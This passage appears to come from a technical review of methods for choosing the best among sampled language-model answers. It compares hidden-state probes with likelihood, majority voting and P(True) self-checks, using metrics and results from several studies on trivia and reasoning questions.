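These choices can change the result a good deal. For example, a probe might score thirty samples for each of two questions. The first question has 15 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, which makes 225 pairs, and the probe orders 60% of them correctly. The second has 29 correct answers and one wrong one, which makes 29 pairs, and the probe orders them all correctly. With no ties, the average within-question AUROC is 0.80, while WQD is 164/254, or about 0.65, because the first question supplies most of the pairs. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' data, the same scores on the same answers gave 0.615 with equal weight for each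 question and 0.583 with equal weight for each pair.

The Volvo B58 question shows how $K$ works. It has two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which make eight correct-incorrect pairs. Sequence likelihood orders three of them correctly, for a $K$ of 0.375. Adjusting the likelihood for answer length gives 0.25. P(True) orders five correctly, for 0.625. It also ties "Volvo Buses" with the incorrect "BMW Group" at 0.980, and half credit for that tie would raise its $K$ to 0.69. The probe orders all eight correctly, so its $K$ is 1, and it is the only one of the four scores with a $K^*$ of 1.

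$K$ counts "BMW" once, even though the model would give that answer about three times in four. In a measure based on samples, pairs with "BMW" would dominate the result. $K$ is more natural for measuring what a model knows, while sample-based measures are closer to the task of reranking.

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that $K^*$ is fragile, because one wrongly labelled answer can flip a question's value between 0 and 1, so they use $K$ as their main measure.

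### The best-calibrated confidence was the worst for choosing

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters, using nine open-weight models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and about 17,000 questions from four collections of maths and reasoning problems. They sampled 30 solutions for each question. None of their confidence scores came from a hidden-state probe, and most of the questions required reasoning rather than recall, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but the issue is the same for any score.

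Their method is a weighted majority vote. Each solution votes for its final answer, and a more confident solution has a bigger vote. With confidence $c_i$ for solution $i$ out of $m$, the weight is

$$\tilde{c}_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(c_j/T)}$$

A very high $T$ makes all the weights equal, which is the same as an ordinary majority vote. A $T$ near zero gives all the weight to the most confident solution. $T$ was chosen separately for each model and type of confidence, using a tenth of the data.

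The comparison covers four types of confidence: the model's probability for the whole solution, adjusted for length; a rating from 0 to 100 that the model writes after its solution; a rating of either 0 or 1; and P(True), which here is the probability that the model writes 1 when giving the 0-or-1 rating. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, after a standard rescaling. The last column shows how many solutions an ordinary majority vote needs to match a weighted vote over ten.

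| Confidence | Calibration error | WQD | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Solution probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The rating of 0 or 1 had by far the best calibration but was the least useful for voting. P(True) was the most useful. With it, a vote over ten solutions did as well as an ordinary vote over 18.6 solutions on average. When both votes used ten solutions, P(True) improved accuracy by only about 1% in relative terms.

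Calibration is a poor guide to how well a score ranks answers to the same question. A score that gave every answer the model's average accuracy would have no calibration error but would be useless for choosing between answers. These results don't show that good calibration is harmful, though, since P(True) had the second-best calibration. Ranking the four types by WQD gave the same order as ranking them by savings. With only four types, that could be luck (a random order would match 1 time in 24), but there is also a good reason to expect it.

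The comparison between the first and last rows is particularly clean because both use the same prompt. One keeps only the digit the model writes, and the other keeps the probability behind it. Rounding to 0 or 1 creates ties between answers to the same question and throws away most of what could have separated them. (The 52.2% must include some credit for ties, whatever the formula says. Without it, a two-valued score could reach that figure only by being a better ranker than P(True).)

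Even the best of these scores ranks answers rather weakly. A WQD of 62.3% means the wrong solution gets the higher confidence in more than a third of pairs. For P(True), WQD varied from 53.5% to 81.4% across models and datasets and did not clearly improve in larger models.

Some of the signal comes from flaws a reader could see. Two PhD students looked at 90 solutions without knowing the confidence scores, and found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of those with low confidence for their question and 33% of those with high confidence. Two of the flaws, reaching a result that wasn't among the options and leaving a calculation unfinished, were strongly associated with low confidence. Ranking may well be harder for factual questions answered with just a name, because there is no working in which such flaws could appear.

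### Difficulty shows early, correctness late

Zhou and colleagues measured both how well certainty scores rank answers to one question and how well they spot hard questions. They had five reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answer competition maths problems and graduate-level science questions. They computed the scores from the model's next-token probabilities. The best-performing score was the logit gap, which is the difference between the logits of the most probable and twentieth most probable tokens, averaged over the response.

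They measured ranking within a question with within-question AUROC. To measure how well certainty separates easy questions from hard ones, they took pairs of questions that the model answers with different accuracy and counted how often the easier one had the higher average certainty. The logit gap scored 0.615 on the first measure and 0.740 on the second. All four kinds of certainty were better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at ranking answers to the same question, in every combination of model and dataset. For GPT-OSS-20B, the logit gap's within-question AUROC was only 0.529, so choosing answers with it would be little better than choosing at random.

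The size of this gap depends partly on which questions are included. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong are the easiest to tell apart, and they can't appear in the within-question measure. When Zhou and colleagues left them out of both measures, the logit gap's pooled AUROC fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the within-question 0.615 was no longer statistically clear. This compares the two abilities more fairly, but pooled tests normally include those questions, so an ordinary pooled AUROC is still a poor guide to within-question ranking. The Qwen3-14B probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* shows the same kind of gap for hidden states.

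The two kinds of information are also found in different parts of the response. Certainty over the first thousand or so tokens indicated a question's difficulty about as well as certainty over the whole response, but short openings hardly helped to choose between responses. The end of the response was more useful for choosing, and the tokens of the final answer gave an average AUROC of 0.633. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes work best on the exact answer tokens.

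Zhou and colleagues' system uses both kinds. It draws more samples when the openings look uncertain, then weights each answer's vote by certainty over its last 500 tokens. It reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 samples, while generating 82.4% fewer tokens. Nearly all of the reduction in tokens came from judging difficulty, and the gain in accuracy came from the weighted vote. So a probe that only spots hard questions can still help decide how many answers to sample or whether to answer at all.

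### A good ranking can still put a wrong answer first

A high $K$ doesn't guarantee a correct choice; only a $K^*$ of 1 does. If a pool has one correct answer and twenty different wrong ones, and the correct answer outscores nineteen of them, $K$ is 0.95, but the selector returns the wrong answer that scored higher. The selector can also choose correctly when $K$ is low. With two correct answers and eight wrong ones, a probe that ranks one correct answer first and the other last has a $K$ of 0.5, and the selector still returns a correct answer.

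Reward models, which score responses by how much people would like them, can be much better at ordering pairs of responses than at picking the best of several. *RMGAP* (2026) describes picking the best as the stricter test, because a single ranking error is enough to fail. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), Skywork-VL-Reward ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly on a video benchmark but picked the best response 46.7% of the time. Two other models had similar accuracy on pairs, at 68.4% and 67.0%, but picked the best response 44.8% and 36.6% of the time.

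What matters is which mistakes the score makes, and the size of the pool changes how much they matter. Consider one question that the model answers correctly half the time, and two invented probes, both with a within-question AUROC of 0.95:

- Probe A gives 5% of the wrong answers a higher score than any correct answer, and ranks everything else perfectly.
- Probe B ranks 90% of the correct answers above every wrong one, and puts the other 10% in the middle of the wrong answers.

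With four samples, A returns a correct answer about 85% of the time and B about 91%. With a hundred samples, B is almost always right, but A is right only about 8% of the time, because a pool that large nearly always contains one of the wrong answers that A overrates. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that accuracy on a question depends on the shape of the whole ROC curve, not just the area under it (AUROC). The curve plots the share of correct answers that score above each possible cut-off against the share of wrong answers that do. The paper also shows that, in general, results with few samples can't predict results with many.

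Taubenfeld and colleagues saw a similar result when they returned the single solution with the highest P(True) instead of taking a vote. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, accuracy was 1.9% lower in relative terms with five samples and 4.5% lower with ten. Doubling the number of samples helped the vote much more, probably because each new sample could be a confident mistake, which rarely decides a vote but can easily have the highest score. Weighted votes can also fail, even when the weights rank the responses perfectly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four responses give the same wrong answer with a weight of 1 each, and a fifth gives the correct answer with a weight of 2, so the wrong answer wins by four to two.

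## Likelihood, majority vote and self-checking prompts as selectors

A probe needs labelled answers and access to hidden states. Likelihood, majority vote and self-checking prompts need neither, so a probe is worth using only if it selects better answers than they do. Each of these methods can be written as a rule that scores every candidate and returns the one with the highest score.

| Selector | Score for answer $a$ | Information used | Typical failure |
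|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | $P(a \mid q)$ | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Favours short and common answers |
| Majority vote | Share of samples that give $a$ | Text of the samples | Returns a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating |
| P(True) | Probability of the label "true" | Probabilities of two labels after a checking prompt | Rates nearly every answer as true |
| Verbal score | Number the model writes | Text of the reply | Many ties |

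### Sequence likelihood

Likelihood seems like the natural selector, because it is the model's own estimate of how probable an answer is as text. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer because it can't change a token once it has chosen it. Suppose a model has to name a novelist and gives "John" a probability of 0.55 as the first token and "Edith" 0.45. After "John", several surnames are about equally likely and the best has a probability of 0.2, so the most likely full name starting with "John" has a probability of 0.11. After "Edith", the model gives "Wharton" 0.9, so "Edith Wharton" has a probability of about 0.41. Greedy decoding still starts with "John", because it is the more likely first token. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022) points out that there is no limit to how much less likely greedy decoding's output can be than the most likely sequence.

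Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer, even when answers are only a few tokens long. When Gekhman and colleagues picked the most likely of a thousand sampled answers, accuracy was slightly higher than with greedy decoding for all three of their models. A probe that beats greedy decoding might therefore have learned only to find the most likely answer, so they include likelihood as a baseline.

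Likelihood favours short answers because it is a product of token probabilities, and each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. In the extreme case, an empty answer scores highest. In an example from *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), the correct translation scores lower than the empty one by its third word. Greedy search hides this problem because it still returns some words. In an example from *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), a model is continuing a story about a girl and her telescope, and its most likely output is to stop at once, with a probability of about 1 in 2,400. The most likely five-token continuation, "Sarah loved astronomy!", has a probability of about 1 in 9,300. Reranking partly protects against this because it can only return an answer the model sampled, and an empty answer this improbable will seldom be in the pool.

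The usual correction takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = P(a \mid q)^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. This removes the automatic penalty for length but can reward padding, because a token raises the score whenever its probability is above the average so far. Two tokens with probabilities 0.3 and 0.9 have a normalised score of 0.52. Adding a third with probability 0.95 raises it to 0.64, even if that token adds nothing to the answer.

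The preference for common answers is harder to correct. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured a name's popularity by how many Wikipedia pages in different languages link to it. Depending on the type of question, roughly 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the correct one. For birthplaces, the typical wrong city was more popular than the typical correct one (186 versus 75), and only 13% of the wrong answers were distinct, so the model kept naming the same few cities. For film directors, the typical wrong name was less popular than the typical correct one (5 versus 21).

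Confidence often rose with popularity too. For GPT-3.5's wrong answers about songs, confidence had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the song and the answer, after controlling for other kinds of popularity. There was almost no such correlation for birthplaces. The song result suggests that selecting by likelihood will tend to favor a famous wrong answer over an obscure right one. These figures don't measure how often that happens, because they compare one greedy answer per question across many questions.

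Likelihood may be even less useful when a model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model states it. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 worked answers to each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from a 7-billion-parameter model. Even when an answer disagreed with the most common choice, the model typically gave that answer's letter a log-probability at least 20 above the next letter's. Across questions, correct answers had very large gaps slightly more often than wrong ones, but Bahuguna found no clear difference among answers to the same question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that a higher log-probability predicted a correct answer when an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning mode was off, but a wrong answer when it was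 on.

### Majority vote

A majority vote doesn't use probabilities directly, but it estimates them. At temperature 1, the expected share of samples that give a particular string is its sequence likelihood. If $C$ is a set of wordings with the same meaning, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i \in C] \;\approx\; \sum_{a \in C} P(a \mid q)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. So the vote is likelihood added up over wordings, plus some sampling noise. With 30 samples, an answer whose true share is 0.30 will typically get a share within about 0.08 of that, which is enough to lose now and then to a rival at 0.25. At temperatures below 1 the vote estimates a sharper distribution, which gives the likely answers a larger lead.

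Summing probability over wordings matters because different wordings of the same answer split its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with "computer" and "PC". Suppose 30 samples contain "JFK" seven times, "John F. Kennedy" six times, "Kennedy" four times, "Lyndon Johnson" nine times and other answers four times. A vote over exact strings selects "Lyndon Johnson" with nine votes, whereas merging the three wordings of Kennedy's name selects Kennedy with 17.

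Majority voting therefore requires deciding which strings are equivalent without looking at the reference answer. Lowercasing and removing punctuation is easy but still counts "JFK" and "Kennedy" as different answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses this kind of simple text normalisation, so its majority vote might do somewhat better if it merged more of the equivalent answers. A language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it may merge answers that refer to different people, since "Kennedy" alone could mean Robert Kennedy.

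*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives the condition for knowing in advance that merging won't help. If the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than the total probability of all the other strings, reassigning that probability can't change the winner.

Majority vote works well when the wrong samples are spread over many different answers. If the right answer appears in 30% of samples and no wrong answer appears in more than 5%, the right answer wins easily. The vote fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and extra samples then make it less accurate. For example, if a question has only two possible answers and each sample is right 40% of the time, a vote over 11 samples is right about 25% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 2%.

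On the science questions, Bahuguna found that a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample for 57% of questions with Qwen2.5-7B and 66% with Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the questions that gained tended to gain a lot. The questions are hard and have four options each, so wrong answers can be split among only three choices.

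Open-ended questions allow more distinct wrong answers, but models still repeat the same ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that errors repeated across all samples are no rarer in larger models, and are sometimes more frequent. Althoubi switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agreed. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of maths problems. It also made wrong answers rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the majority vote's overall accuracy.

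A probe can select a different answer from the majority vote because its score doesn't depend on how many samples gave the same answer. That count is itself decent evidence that an answer is correct, so the probe's choice is not necessarily better.

### Asking the model to check an answer

Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) prompt shows the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and stops just before the reply. A model may accept a proposed answer that it would never write on its own, so P(True) can differ greatly from likelihood.

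The next token could be anything, including "The" or a line break, so Gekhman and colleagues compute the probability over the two labels alone. If $\ell_T$ and $\ell_F$ are the logits of the "true" and "false" labels, then

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\ell_T}}{e^{\ell_T}+e^{\ell_F}} = \sigma(\ell_T - \ell_F)$$

The margin $m = \ell_T - \ell_F$ is also the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities, because the normalising term is the same for both and cancels.

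Scoring answers using only the probabilities of "true" and "false" can change which answer wins. Suppose the model gives "true" 0.45 and "false" 0.05 for one candidate, and "true" 0.60 and "false" 0.30 for another, with the rest going to other words. The raw probability of "true" favours the second candidate. Dividing it by the combined probability of the two labels gives scores of 0.90 and 0.67, which favour the first.

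Tokenizers encode "True", "true" and the same words with a leading space as different tokens, so *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) takes the largest logit among the variants of each label. It keeps the labels in English whatever the language of the prompt, because in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi at least one of the two translated labels usually takes several tokens.

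Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples, P(True) usually stayed close to 50%. It improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt also listed five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them. A selector that uses this prompt is not purely a self-check, because the model can see which answers recur. Many newer models instead give very high scores. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports scores near 1.0 for most answers to scientific questions, with no meaningful correlation between score and correctness.

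Another option is to ask the model to score an answer with a number. Gekhman and colleagues tried probabilities from 0 to 1 and ratings on several scales, but dropped them after poor results in early experiments. They note that such scores have mainly worked on reasoning tasks. Part of the problem is that models write only a few different numbers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that models asked to rate responses out of five or ten often gave tied scores, which it had to break at random. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) computes the score from the probabilities of the digit tokens instead. This removes most repeated values but raised AUROC by only 0.9 percentage points, so ties weren't the main problem there.

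### Adding up scores over equivalent answers

A vote counts how often an answer occurs and ignores how good each copy looks. Returning the top-scoring candidate does the opposite. One rule covers both, by adding up the scores $s$ of all the samples in each set $C$ of equivalent answers and returning the set with the largest total:

$$S(C) = \sum_{i:\, a_i \in C} s(q, a_i)$$

This is an ordinary majority vote when $s = 1$ for every sample, and a weighted vote when $s$ is a probe score or P(True). Taubenfeld and colleagues tested a version with a temperature that adjusts it between a majority vote and picking the highest-scoring sample.

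The sum depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. One sample with a score of 0.9 loses to two equivalent samples with 0.5 each (1.0 in total), but if the scores are squared first, it wins by 0.81 to 0.50. Squaring would not affect a selector that returns the top-scoring candidate. Adding a constant to every score also pushes the sum towards an ordinary vote. This is a problem for a probe trained with a pairwise loss, which leaves the constant arbitrary. Taubenfeld and colleagues' softmax weights avoid this because a constant added to every score cancels.

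Weighting each sample by $P(a \mid q)$ counts likelihood twice, because samples already occur in proportion to their likelihood. An answer with two wordings at 0.2 each has a total probability of 0.4 and should beat an answer with one wording at 0.3. Double counting gives $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$ against $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the less probable answer wins. A correct sum of likelihoods includes each distinct string only once.

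Evidence for weighted votes on reasoning tasks is mixed. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) weighted votes using scores from a small network that takes hidden states as input, and this beat an ordinary vote on all three benchmarks with both models. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, mostly with weights taken from the model's outputs, and none clearly beat an ordinary vote.

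### Which company makes the Volvo B58?

Gekhman and colleagues' case of the Volvo bus and the BMW engine shows how the rules come apart. These are Gemma 2 9B's scores for the five sampled answers and for the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which the authors added by hand:

| Answer | Correct | $P(a \mid q)$ | $P_{\text{norm}}$ | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
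| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses (added) | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

The paper doesn't give vote counts, but "BMW" should make up about 761 of a thousand samples at temperature 1 and "Volvo" about 12. From these numbers one can work out what each rule returns:

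| Rule | Sampled answers only | With "Volvo Buses" added |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | BMW | BMW |
| Length-normalised likelihood | BMW | BMW |
| Majority vote | BMW | BMW |
| P(True) | BMW Group | Tie between BMW Group and Volvo Buses |
| Highest probe score | Volvo | Volvo Buses |
| Probe scores summed over all samples | BMW | BMW |

Merging wordings that mean the same thing can't change the winner of the vote. All the strings other than "BMW" have a combined probability of 0.239, so "BMW" would win even if every one of them meant Volvo. Length normalisation makes the ranking somewhat worse by moving "BMW Group" above "Volvo". The scores are consistent with "BMW Group" having three tokens and "Volvo" two (probably the name and an end marker), and the highly probable opening "BMW" raises the average for "BMW Group".

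P(True) comes closer, putting "Volvo" only just below "BMW", whereas likelihood puts it 60 times lower. It also ranks "Volvo Buses" joint first, although the model never sampled that answer. The tie may be a rounding effect. The three distinct scores above one half all match multiples of 1/256, the spacing of numbers in that range in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Any margin between about 3.8 and 4.0 would give a score that rounds to 0.980, so higher precision might have put either answer first.

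The probe is the only score that ranks the correct sampled answer, "Volvo", first, but its margin is narrow, at 0.080 against 0.065 for "BMW Group". A slightly different training set could plausibly have reversed that order. If probe scores are summed over all the samples, "BMW" wins, because its roughly 761 copies at 0.024 total 18.3, while the 12 copies of "Volvo" at 0.080 total just under 1. Counting each distinct string once also fails if "BMW" and "BMW Group" are treated as the same answer, because their combined score is 0.089. With Taubenfeld and colleagues' weights, "Volvo" would win only at a temperature below about 0.013.

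Adding "Volvo Buses" makes the probe's choice much more secure, but a deployed selector would never have had that option. The authors also chose this case to make a point, and one could as easily find a question where the vote is right and the probe overrules it.

### Reading the margin instead of the verdict

If a model calls nearly every answer "true", its verdicts are useless for choosing between them, but the margin between its scores for "true" and "false" may still help. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, published in September 2026, tested how much of a probe's advantage remains when it is compared with these margins instead of the verdicts.

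The study uses 600 short logic problems, made by setting each of 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. Each problem has a true conclusion and a false one that differs by a single change of meaning, such as a negation. In each of the 1,200 trials, the model sees a problem's premises and one of its conclusions and must reply YES or NO. Because every problem appears once with each conclusion, a score that reflected only the problem's difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.5. The probe is linear, and the researchers tested it only on proof structures it was not trained on.

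| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of YES/NO verdict | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after shifting the threshold | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |

Each verdict in the first row is whichever of the two labels has the higher logit. When the 8B model generated free text instead, it produced neither label in 113 of the 1,200 trials, and its accuracy fell to 0.848.

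On a test with equal numbers of true and false conclusions, the AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict equals its accuracy, so the first three rows are comparable. Using the margin instead of the verdict closes 80% to 85% of the gap between verdict and probe at all three model sizes. The probe's AUROC is still higher than the margin's, by 0.076 with the smallest model and about 0.01 with the other two.

The smallest model answered YES every single time. Its margins did differ between true and false conclusions, but they were all above zero, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above it. Write the margin as $m(q,a) = b + r(q,a)$, where $b$ is a constant lean towards YES and $r$ is the part that depends on the problem and the conclusion. The verdict is YES whenever $m > 0$, so a large enough $b$ makes every verdict YES. Comparing two answers removes it:

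$$m(q,a_1) - m(q,a_2) = r(q,a_1) - r(q,a_2)$$

For example, suppose a correct answer has a margin of 6.0 and a wrong one has a margin of 4.5. Both get the verdict "true", with P(True) at 0.998 and 0.989, but the correct answer still ranks higher. Subtracting 5 from both margins gives 1.0 and −0.5, which makes both verdicts right too.

The study made this kind of correction by fitting one number on 29 structures and applying it to the thirtieth, which raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect, moving the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raising accuracy to 82%, while the order of the trials stayed broadly similar. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy fell steadily as the bias towards one answer grew. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over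 Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards yes and others towards no.

Reranking therefore doesn't require correcting the threshold. The model's bias toward yes or no can vary between questions without affecting the ranking, as long as it is the same for every answer to a given question. For a fair comparison between a probe and P(True), it is enough to rank answers by the margin, or by P(True) with enough precision to avoid ties. Comparing the probe only with the model's yes-or-no verdicts would be unfair.

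Gekhman and colleagues avoided that mistake because their P(True) is the sigmoid of a margin, so it already has the benefit that the September 2026 study describes. P(True) beat both forms of likelihood for every model and type of question, but the probe still ranked answers better. Shifting the threshold wouldn't help with the Volvo B58 question either, because subtracting the same amount from every margin leaves "BMW Group" above "Volvo". So the study's claim that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output logits holds for its logic problems but doesn't explain the gap between the probe and P(True) on obscure factual questions.

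There are other reasons to doubt that the margin does as well on facts. The logic problems are artificial, and the larger models solve them easily. On a task where the smallest model could only partly track an ant's moves across a grid, the probe's lead over the margin grew to 0.118 (0.704 against 0.587). In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, the best version of P(True) had an AUROC on trivia of 0.74 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama 3, against 0.85 and 0.83 for the probe, though these are pooled figures.

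The comparison with P(True) may also have favoured the probe, which Gekhman and colleagues trained and tuned on labelled questions, while P(True) got a single prompt with no worked examples. Their prompt used the letters "A" and "B" as labels, and the September 2026 study found that arbitrary letters can produce badly wrong scores. With "B" standing for a valid conclusion, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one option order, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. Gekhman and colleagues' P(True) can't have failed that badly, because it was the best of their output-based scores. But a more even comparison would use some of the same labelled questions to choose P(True)'s label words, option order and a few worked examples.

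## Choosing among four to thirty-two answers to trivia questions

Three studies have compared a probe with a majority vote on small pools of sampled TriviaQA answers, and they reach different conclusions. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* reports that a probe improves accuracy, with large gains on some kinds of question. Yudin reports a gain of five percentage points over the vote. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a near tie and advises against using its probe as a reranker.

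The vote is the baseline that matters most here, because anyone who has already paid for the samples gets it almost free.

The studies differ in nearly every design choice:

| | Orgad and colleagues | Yudin | *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per question | 30 | 4 | 32 |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning models | No | No | Yes |
| Training examples | Single greedy answers | Pairs of right and wrong answers to one question | Single sampled answers |
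| Hidden states used | Exact answer, one layer | Whole answer, eight layers | Last token before the answer, one layer |

### Seven models on one trivia collection

The next table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions answered correctly. "Random" means returning one sample at random. Models labelled "Instruct" were also trained to follow instructions, while plain Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B are base models, which only continue text.

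| Source | Model | Greedy | Random | Vote | Probe | Probe minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 63 | 54 | 65 | 62 | −3 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 66 | 58 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 | +4 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69 | 67 | 71 | 73 | +2 |
| Yudin | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | – | – | 51.3 | 56.4 | +5.1 |
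| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* | Qwen3-14B | – | 72.9 | 77.1 | 77.8 | +0.7 |
| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* | Ministral-3-8B | – | 66.4 | 72.8 | 71.7 | −1.1 |

(The random figures for Qwen and Ministral come from a separate set of ten samples per question.)

The probe beat the vote by 2 to 5 points for three Instruct models that don't reason before answering. For three other models the two methods were within about a point of each other, and for Mistral-7B the probe was 3 points worse.

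Greedy decoding is a weaker baseline. The probe beat it by 8 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the vote alone beat it by 4, so half of that improvement needs no probe. For Mistral-7B, the probe was 8 points more accurate than random choice but a point less accurate than greedy decoding. At temperature 1, a random sample from the two base models is 8 or 9 points less accurate than the greedy answer, so the probe has to add that much just to match greedy decoding. The Instruct models have almost no such gap, probably because their extra training concentrates probability on fewer answers.

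Comparisons between rows from different studies need care. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a slightly newer version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, yet its vote scored 20 points lower on nominally the same questions. The questions, prompts or grading must have differed a good deal.

### When most samples agree on a wrong answer

Behind these averages are much larger gains and losses on particular kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues sorted the questions by what the 30 samples contained:

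| Category | What the samples look like |
|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | The model declines at least half the time |
| Consistently correct | At least half the samples are correct |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half the samples give the same wrong answer |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, with counts no more than five apart |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers appear |

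The consistently correct questions are split into those with only correct samples and those with a few errors. The consistently incorrect questions, and the questions with many different answers, are each split by whether a correct answer appears at all. Selectors can differ in accuracy only on questions with both correct and incorrect samples.

On questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct consistently answered incorrectly, but with at least one correct sample, the vote scored 0 and the probe 0.53. On questions it consistently answered correctly, with a few errors, the vote scored 0.99 and the probe 0.89.

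The vote scores zero in the first group by definition, because a question enters that group only if one wrong answer makes up at least half the samples, and such an answer wins the vote unless there is a tie. Any rule that sometimes departs from the majority, including random choice, will therefore look better than the vote in this group. Each of these questions has between 1 and 15 correct samples out of 30, so random choice would score between 0.03 and 0.50.

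That range is a fairer baseline for the probe than zero, and the probe still scores above it. Even if every question in the group had the maximum of 15 correct samples, random choice would average only 0.50. The probe's scores therefore contain some information about which samples were correct.

The probe's 10-point loss on the mostly correct questions has the same cause. By definition, at least half of the samples for these questions are correct, so the majority vote almost always succeeds, and departing from it can hardly do anything but lower accuracy.

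Switching from the vote to the probe gains an average of 0.53 correct answers per mostly incorrect question and loses 0.10 per mostly correct question. For these two groups, the gains and losses cancel out when there are about five mostly correct questions for every mostly incorrect one.

Using the probe on the first group and the vote on the second would help, but telling the groups apart requires the reference answer, which a deployed system doesn't have. It has only the sample counts, which might show that one answer has, say, 20 of the 30 samples and other answers have the rest. Both groups look like this, as do many questions for which no sample is correct.

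In a hypothetical set of 100 such questions, the majority is right on 75, wrong on 10 that have a correct sample, and wrong on 15 that have none. At the measured rates, the vote gets about 74 right and the probe about 72. If the hypothetical numbers are 60, 25 and 15 instead, the vote gets about 59 and the probe about 67. Which rule is better depends on how often the model's majority answer is right, and that can't be determined from the category scores for a new set of questions.

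A partial solution might be to predict each question's category. Orgad and colleagues found that hidden states carry information about the type of error a model is likely to make. At the measured rates, switching to the probe would raise expected accuracy whenever the chance that a question is mostly incorrect is more than about a fifth of the chance that it is mostly correct. This threshold is low, but it assumes that the average gains and losses still hold among the questions the predictor selects.

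Errors that a model repeats confidently may be hard for a probe to detect. In a multiple-choice experiment in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Qwen3-14B answered each exam question with its options in four orders. A probe still gave an average score of 0.67 to wrong answers that the model chose in all four.

Orgad and colleagues take the gain on mostly incorrect questions as a sign that a model can encode the correct answer and still keep generating a wrong one. The 0.53 gives this some support, since chance can't account for it. But by the same reasoning, on the mostly correct questions the model would encode a wrong answer about a tenth of the time while it keeps generating the right one. A more modest reading is that the probe and the vote are both imperfect evidence, and their errors only partly overlap. Selecting the questions on which one of them fails will always make the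 other look good.

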